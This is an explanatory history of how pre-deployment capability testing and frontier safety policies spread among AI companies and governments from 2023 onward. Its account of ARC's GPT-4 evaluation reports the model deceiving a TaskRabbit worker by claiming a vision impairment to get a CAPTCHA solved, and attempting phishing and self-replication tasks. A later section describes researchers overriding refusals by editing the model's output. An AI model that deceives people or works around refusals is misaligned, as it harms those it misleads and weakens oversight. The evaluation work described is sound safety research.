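# How pre-deployment capability testing spread as an industry norm, 2023 to 2026

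## What pre-deployment testing is and how to tell whether it has become a norm

Pre-deployment testing is the practice of testing a new AI model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. These tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, check whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, or acting autonomously. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies adopted this testing, began to publish results, and let outside organisations and governments run tests too. At first, no law required them to. The practice may have become a norm, meaning that others expect it of an AI company, or companies may have kept it up only while it suited them.

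Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions argued for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They said developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training, release and security, and that policymakers need the results too. They also called for "alignment evaluations", which test a model's tendency to use its capabilities for harm. Capability tests can reasonably leave out that tendency, because a malicious user can misuse a model that isn't inclined to cause harm on its own.

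### A test from start to finish

Biological weapons are a convenient example because nearly every frontier safety policy covers them. Such a policy is a company's published statement of which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven cover biological weapons.

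The developer first narrows a general fear to a specific danger. In OpenAI's policy, the danger is that a model gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not count.

Testers can't have a novice build a weapon, so they use other tasks as proxies. Biologists identify the steps where an untrained person would get stuck, and testers write problems about those steps, such as questions on laboratory protocols. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a "bottleneck assessment". Testers can also run an uplift trial, which measures how much working with the model helps novices. Anthropic ran one with its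 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also measured how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen.

The testers then try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They may let it search the web or run code, and allow it several attempts at each task, because a single answer to a bare question would understate what a determined user could get out of it. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain a commitment to elicitation.

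Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that trained biologists solve 60 of 100 protocol problems, and the developer decides that a model scoring 60 would be of real help to a novice. If a model solves only 20, even with good tools and many attempts, it falls well short, and the developer can set the threat aside for now. A model that solves 75 has passed the threshold, but its score does not prove that a novice could now make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may reflect little more than general microbiology. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a high score is that it has one, provided that the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability.

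When a model crosses a threshold, the developer should add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As of December 2025, nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release. Real verdicts tend to be less clear-cut than the one in the invented example. OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" risk because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. It later judged that its deep research system, without safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help.

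### How testing becomes visible

Outsiders cannot judge a test that a company runs in private. Three practices make testing visible, and observers can track how they spread from year to year.

One is the publication of system cards, the public documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. Some companies call them model cards. The developer chooses what goes in, so a system card is evidence of what the company was willing to report.

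Another is the use of third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer such as METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may check the developer's own work, for instance by re-running its tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. An evaluator that applies its own methods is more independent and can find a danger the developer never thought to look for, whereas one that designs a test to order is closer to a contractor. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside testing to the developer and presents its report as a description of current practice "rather than prescribed standards". In August 2025 it still called the field "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do the work. Because the Forum is the companies' own association, this is some evidence that they did not yet regard outside testing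 as an obligation.

Governments also test models, and a developer may sign a testing agreement that gives a government body access to its models, often before release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute to do this testing in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American counterpart, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Governments can offer data and expertise in highly specialised or classified areas that private evaluators mostly cannot. The Forum concedes that a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise to test properly in these areas.

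### Habit and norm

A norm is a practice that others expect, so a company that skips it has to give an excuse or face consequences. A company that always launches its products on a Tuesday only has a habit, because nobody demands a reason if it launches one on a Thursday. Counting system cards cannot show whether pre-deployment testing is a norm or a habit, because either could produce the same number of them.

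Political scientists met this problem when they studied how standards of conduct spread among states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and holds that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. Oughtness can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from how actors justify what they do. For example, the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but continued to explain why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against mines. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate this kind of evidence from behaviour to avoid circular reasoning. If the only evidence of a testing norm is that companies test, the norm can't also explain why they test.

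They also describe a life cycle. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few influential actors to adopt it, usually by working through an organisation. If enough actors join, the norm reaches a tipping point and "cascades", as others adopt it to gain legitimacy, to fit in, or to be well thought of. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage over more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty. In the final stage, people take the norm for granted and follow it without discussion. Many norms never get that far. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or can predict when it will.

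This scheme fits AI companies only in part. Evidence from states suggests that tipping rarely happens before a third of them have adopted a norm. Among a dozen companies, a third is four, and a change of management at one of those four could bring the number back below a third. The idea of critical actors, those without whom the norm cannot achieve its purpose, is more useful. A country that neither makes nor uses land mines adds little by renouncing them. Likewise, a promise to test from a company whose models are far behind the most capable ones matters much less than what the few leading companies do.

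In the theory, repeated procedure can also consolidate a norm, as can professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do the work. A company that employs evaluators and builds its launch schedule around them may keep testing without ever deciding to. From outside, a norm that everyone takes for granted looks just like a habit until a company stops testing, because in both cases companies comply and nobody remarks on it.

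### What a breach can show

A missing system card does not by itself prove that the norm was never real. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, point out that a drunk driver breaks the law against drunk driving but does not refute it, and that even widespread drunk driving need not do so. Much depends on how the community judges the breach and responds to it, so they look at what the offender says and whether others accept it. Conduct alone settles the matter only where breaches are "widespread, persistent, and unexcused."

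Kratochwil and Ruggie describe a case that scholars have interpreted very differently. After the unrest of May 1968, France imposed emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". It received both under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, although in Kratochwil and Ruggie's view neither the facts nor the trade rules justified the measures. Other scholars saw the episode as cynicism and a sign that respect for the rules was eroding, but Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the request and the reply showed the understanding on which the trade system rested.

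When an AI company releases a model without a system card, its response can help show whether publishing one is a norm. If the company says that the card will follow in a few weeks, or that the model is too close to an earlier one to need new tests, it concedes that people were entitled to expect a card. If it says that nobody has any business expecting one, it rejects the norm. If it says nothing and nobody asks, there may be no norm to reject. Excuses are good evidence that a company recognises an expectation, but they take little effort to write, so they are poor evidence of how much the company would give up to meet it.

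The best evidence that the norm has persisted comes from companies that keep testing and publishing the results when they have reasons not to. Testing is easy to keep up when no rival is about to launch and the results are reassuring. It is harder when another week of tests means losing customers to a competitor, when the results would embarrass the company, or when an outside evaluator might find something the company would rather not publish. Even then, a company may be testing because it wants to know what it is selling, or only because the law requires it. The norm's influence is easiest to see where neither motive would be enough.

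### Five questions

"The company tested its model before release" can describe very different things. Five questions make the claim precise enough to compare across companies and years:

1. Who tests: the developer alone, a third-party evaluator, or a government?
2. How early do they test?
3. What access and how much time do the testers get?
4. What does the developer publish?
5. What follows when a company leaves any of this out?

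Timing matters because a test that ends after the launch cannot affect the decision to launch. Even a test just before the launch may come late, since companies often use a new model in their own operations (internal deployment) well before the public sees it. Access matters because outside evaluators may get an earlier version of the model or too little time to use it before release. Re-running a developer's tests, for example, may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as often difficult to achieve. Publishing a score without the method behind it gives readers little to check.

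### Practice before March 2023

The system card descends from the model card, which addressed quite different concerns. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, for instance by age, sex or skin type. They were responding to cases such as commercial face recognition, where serious errors on darker-skinned women came to light only after the systems were in use. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and they hardly discussed severe misuse. They also observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting results. They contributed the expectation, or at least the hope, that a model should arrive with a document about its performance.

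OpenAI came closer to the later practice in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model built in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). It feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the smallest in February and the rest in steps over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four outside institutions studied the model during that time, under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies learned the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly. In a Cornell study, readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of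 the time. The figure was around 75 per cent for the two larger versions, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles.

GPT-2 does fairly well on the five questions. Outsiders had months to test it, their work informed decisions about the larger versions, and OpenAI published the findings. But OpenAI had not announced a threshold that would have stopped a release, and there was no clear penalty for skipping testing. A few developers took similar care, and one student who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers. Another group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done, and Solaiman and colleagues report this without criticism.

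The example did not become a rule. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one. Large companies increasingly restricted access to their strongest language models and did not release some of them at all, such as DeepMind's Gopher. Restricting access can limit misuse even if no one has measured what the model can do. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model's weights, the files needed to run it, leaked within twelve days.

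It is hard to establish how many models were released in those years with little or no testing for dangerous capabilities, because nobody had to report such tests or explain their absence. Opinion was also unsettled, with only about half of researchers in natural language processing saying that professionals should bear ethical responsibility for the misuse of systems they release. Solaiman cited that figure in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card.

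## 2023: the GPT-4 system card and the voluntary promises

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It spent six months before the launch on safety research and testing, which it described in a system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The idea of a system card came partly from Mitchell and colleagues' model cards. OpenAI kept their concern with bias and added sections on weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of a model copying itself.

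### What outsiders tested in GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than fifty, in fields including nuclear risk, chemistry, law and education. They red-teamed GPT-4, deliberately attacking it to find its flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection process probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

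Some of these experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It could re-engineer some known biochemical compounds, but the experts could not get it to design new ones, and many of its answers were too vague or impractical to use. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool and, starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, found similar compounds for sale. The supplier asked for a laboratory address, but the tester received the compound at home.

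OpenAI used these findings to choose which automatic tests to build and to retrain GPT-4 to refuse more of the dangerous requests. But it did not name any finding that would have held back the release. For example, the card reports that GPT-4 could save a would-be weapon maker several hours, but OpenAI set no limit on how much time saved would be acceptable.

### ARC's test of autonomous replication

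OpenAI asked an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to test for one danger, that GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one exchange, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, and the worker asked whether it was a robot.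 Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA. ARC found the versions of the model it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

The test had two large gaps. ARC had only early versions of GPT-4, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), as a determined user with access to the weights might. The public version could handle longer texts and solve some problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that limits in these areas had helped hold the earlier versions back. OpenAI said that judging this risk reliably would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

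The choice of version affected the results. Later in 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password on a computer to phishing a student who had agreed to take part. The launched GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, according to *ARC Evals new report*, a post about the same work. OpenAI had described the launched version as much safer, which was true of the answers it gave to ordinary users, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse. But a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. When the model wrote that it could not complete a task, Kinniment and colleagues replaced that statement with one saying it would make a plan, and let it continue. They overrode ten refusals this way in a single phishing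 run.

The second evaluation was consistent with ARC's original verdict. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and in the phishing run the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. In March, though, ARC had extrapolated its verdict on the released model from weaker ones. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that their results did not set an upper limit on the risk, since better tools or further training could produce more capable agents. They thought the tests offered little assurance about the next generation of models unless testers also examined those models during training.

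ARC Evals described itself as a partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought it might one day propose voluntary safety standards and certify companies against them. It published an update on its work with GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March, three days after GPT-4 launched, according to METR's list of research. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, ARC was a norm entrepreneur, and two of the companies whose example mattered most listened to it.

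OpenAI also feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards and spread bad norms, and it asked forecasters how its handling of the launch might affect that risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce it. But a company that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which was a reason for companies to make their promises together.

### The White House commitments

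In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the administration announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to join.

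The July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, two of which directly concern testing. In the first, companies promise "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases within scope, and promise to draw on independent experts. They also agree to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. OpenAI had called self-replication a speculative risk in March, four months before seven companies agreed to test for it.

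The sixth commitment is to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests of the model's fitness for release. Companies only have to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help someone make one. But the company decides what is responsible, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it withheld a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

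Most of the seven companies already red-teamed their models internally, as KTVZ reported in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, but they had never all committed to letting outside experts test models before release. The White House stressed testing before release in its introduction to the July text and again in its September announcement. The red-teaming commitment itself refers only to testing "for" major releases. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify which version outsiders should get or for how long. An arrangement like ARC's, with early versions and no fine-tuning, could have satisfied it.

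On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported that the commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted the lack of detail on how companies would decide whether to release a model or let anyone download it. Meta had made some of its most advanced models freely available, while most of the other companies were more cautious about doing so, and the announcement did not address this disagreement. A company could find something alarming in testing, publish the finding and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

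Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises therefore did not apply to GPT-4 itself, or to any new model that was weaker overall than the best of July 2023, even if it was unusually good at a particular subject such as chemistry. A company that stayed behind GPT-4 would have had no models to test or report on. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has already produced.

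The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, and the companies later kept them to very different degrees. But if one of these companies released a leading model without a report, critics could now point to a written promise it had endorsed, which they could not do when GPT-2 came out.

### A duty to report, and its repeal

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of this compulsory. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general models with serious potential for misuse, which the order called "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing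 operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The passage contains no explicit duty to test, although the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, describes the section as requiring both testing and reporting. The reports went to the government, not the public, so the order did little to help anyone else compare companies.

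Congress had not passed a law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. That made the duty quick to create and easy to remove. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so by their own wording the commitments outlived the order.

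### Bletchley and a role for governments

Three days after Biden signed the order, governments and companies discussed testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers attended the session. The companies included Mistral and xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. Britain chaired the session and published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023).

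The participants acknowledged that developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests, and that new models should undergo rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their own countries. They planned to build up their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where a model would be used, as far as they safely could.

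The UK government presented the Bletchley text as an agreed plan for safety testing, but it was a chair's summary and set no terms of access. In it, no company committed to handing over a particular model or to waiting for a government's findings before launching. Under the White House text, companies can choose the independent experts who do the outside testing. The new element at Bletchley was that governments, with companies present, took on some responsibility for making sure outside testing happened.

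Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same day to do its share of the testing. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate advanced models. The government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it mainly wanted to avoid being surprised by rapid advances in AI and to make sure that developers were not "marking their own homework". The institute's first job was to prepare tests for the powerful models expected in 2024, including open-source ones, before they launched.

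The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all welcomed the institute in the same announcement, and Microsoft's president promised support and close collaboration. None of the statements the government published included a specific promise of access to an unreleased model, but they did put the companies on record as accepting that a government could legitimately test their models. That would have made it harder for a company to justify refusing later.

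### The first frontier safety policies

None of these texts settled what should happen if a test went badly. Anthropic tried to answer that question in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, and OpenAI did the same in the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for the next level every time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, including during training, and also every three months. It credited ARC Evals with originating the broader idea of such a policy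 and helping to develop these commitments.

Under the policy, if a test during training suggested that a model would give people without expertise substantial help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would need the security and safeguards it had prescribed for level 3. If they weren't ready, it would have to pause. The commitment covered training as well as release because a thief could steal the weights of a dangerous model that its developer had never released.

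OpenAI would use a scorecard to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It would rate the model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release only a model that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could further develop only one that scored high or lower. It would repeat the tests whenever effective computing power doubled during training. OpenAI later rated o1-preview "medium" on this scale, the highest rating that still allowed a release. With GPT-4, OpenAI had published findings and then made a judgement that no stated rule constrained, whereas the new framework publicly specified in advance which ratings would rule out a release.

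Both companies designed their own tests, decided how to score them and could amend their policies, though Anthropic required its board to approve changes and OpenAI allowed its board to overrule management. People soon disagreed about whether policies of this kind helped at all. The policies did at least make one type of failure visible, because a company that released a model above its own limit would be breaking its own rule.

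### What the texts of 2023 required

The texts share a vocabulary of testing and safety, but they asked companies for different things.

| Requirement | Main texts that contained it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| A test | White House commitments; Bletchley statement; Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | How good a test has to be |
| A report | White House commitments (to the public); Executive Order 14110 (to the US government, until January 2025) | How much a company may withhold from the public |
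| Outside access | White House commitments (independent experts); Bletchley statement (evaluations that governments help to bring about) | Which version of the model, how early and for how long |
| A decision that depends on the result | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Who checks the company's own verdict |

Agreements that covered more companies required less of them when a test result was bad. By September, fifteen companies had promised the White House to test their models and report on them, but this did not commit any of them to withhold a model. Two companies set firm limits, but only for themselves, and each could loosen its own rules. The only legal duty was to report, and it lasted less than fifteen months. At the end of 2023, the closest thing to a working example of outside access was still ARC's few experiments on early versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had arranged before anyone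 asked it to promise anything.

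## 2024: governments gain access to unreleased models

In April 2024, nearly six months after Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), Politico reported that most leading companies were not letting the institute test their models before release. According to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

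### An unclear promise

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He did not dispute governments' right to test models, so in Kratochwil and Ruggie's terms his reply is closer to an excuse than to a rejection. But "nice idea" suggests that he did not yet regard testing as an obligation.

The institute and the companies had already clashed in February over the terms of testing, as the Financial Times reported and China Daily relayed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was putting the agreement into practice. A government spokesperson added that ministers would expect companies to act before launch if testing revealed risks.

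On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked whether the institute had seen the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed anything at its request. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, but she would not name any because the information was commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). In its report of 28 May, the committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models. According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government to list the models tested, summarise the findings and say whether any developer had made changes as a result.

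The companies had clearly fallen short of what the government had told the public to expect, but it is hard to say whether they had broken a promise, because nobody had published one in any detail. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had only announced at Bletchley that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. Accounts also differ on which companies had made a promise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, whereas the newsletter's list of companies that fell short includes Meta.

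Meanwhile, UK AISI tested the models it could get, which were already public. Its *Fourth progress report*, published in May, announced the institute's first technical results, from an exercise in April. The institute had more than thirty technical researchers by then, so it was not short of staff.

Access improved soon afterwards. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, UK AISI tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The two governments had agreed on 1 April to develop tests together, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the access must have been shallow, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the post could also cite a precedent for deeper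 access, since Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn some of its safety measures down or off.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to new safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Seven of them, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, had not joined the White House commitments.

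Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Sixteen companies had now accepted this principle, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted before. Each would choose its own thresholds, however, and could later change its approach if it publicly explained why.

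The passages on outside testing are weaker. Companies must assess risks before deployment, and when they do, they "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties, a company's home government and other bodies that this government considers suitable. Companies must also explain "how, if at all," they involve governments, academics and others in assessing their models, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

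In the Seoul text, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the United States, so the text gave the British institute no independent claim to access their models. When Computer Weekly asked the British government about the missing access and whether it would make the commitments compulsory, the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

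The number of signatories later rose to twenty, including Nvidia, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The commitments did not designate a body to check which signatories had published a framework in time. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies when they signed, but it is less clear how many of the others had one ready for Paris. The Montreal institute observed that speakers at that summit emphasised the benefits of AI more than its risks.

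METR's December 2025 comparison covered twelve policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the same month, also assessed the frameworks of twelve developers. If no other frameworks existed at the time, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

The 2025 assessment gave the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Still, the deadline produced documents that critics could compare and score, which the White House commitments had not done.

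### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

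Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentions no power to block a release, make a company wait for the results or require fixes. The parties did not publish the full terms, so outsiders could not tell how many days of access the institute would get, or to which version of a model. Nevertheless, two of the leading developers had now agreed in writing to give a government access to unreleased models, which Bletchley had left unsettled. The parties used this arrangement until they renegotiated it in 2026.

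In Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), Jack Clark welcomed the chance to have the institute test Anthropic's models before widespread deployment. Four months earlier, he had called such testing very difficult. He may have found it easier to cooperate with his own government, or the practical problems may have been smaller than he feared.

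### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes first used this access together in the autumn. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, each with a long technical report.

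Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards against harmful requests. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The second exercise added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. The institutes made these comparisons because releasing a model that could do no more than those people had already used for months would probably add little danger.

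For many tests, the institutes turned the model into an agent. A program gave the model a task and a list of tools, ran each of its commands in an isolated computer environment, and showed it the output until it finished or ran out of steps. Before running the full set of tasks, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed any faults that were holding the model back.

The cyber tasks were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, since an attacker can also try again. For the task of improving machine-learning models, a score of 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means matching the best human result.

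| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
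| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The British set contained only 14 apprentice-level tasks in the Sonnet exercise, so the gap between 36 and 29 per cent amounts to a single task. The upgraded Sonnet was tested in both exercises, which gives a rough check on how stable the scores were. In the second, it scored 46 per cent on the apprentice tasks instead of 36, and 49 per cent at improving machine-learning models instead of 57. Between the exercises, the American institute had changed the limits on time and number of steps and doubled the number of attempts. Even so, the shifts were about as large as the lead Sonnet had held over its nearest rival. The o1 report gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46 per cent in its summary but 36 per cent in its detailed results, and NIST's post also gives 36.

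o1 solved every public cyber challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

The British testers also worked alongside Sonnet to see how much human help it needed, according to the technical report on the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In one task, which required an attacker to exploit three weaknesses, Sonnet consistently found two of them but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. In another, the testers gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program, but it still failed to produce a working attack. This kind of probing is more informative about the danger than a percentage score because it shows where a real attacker using the model would get stuck.

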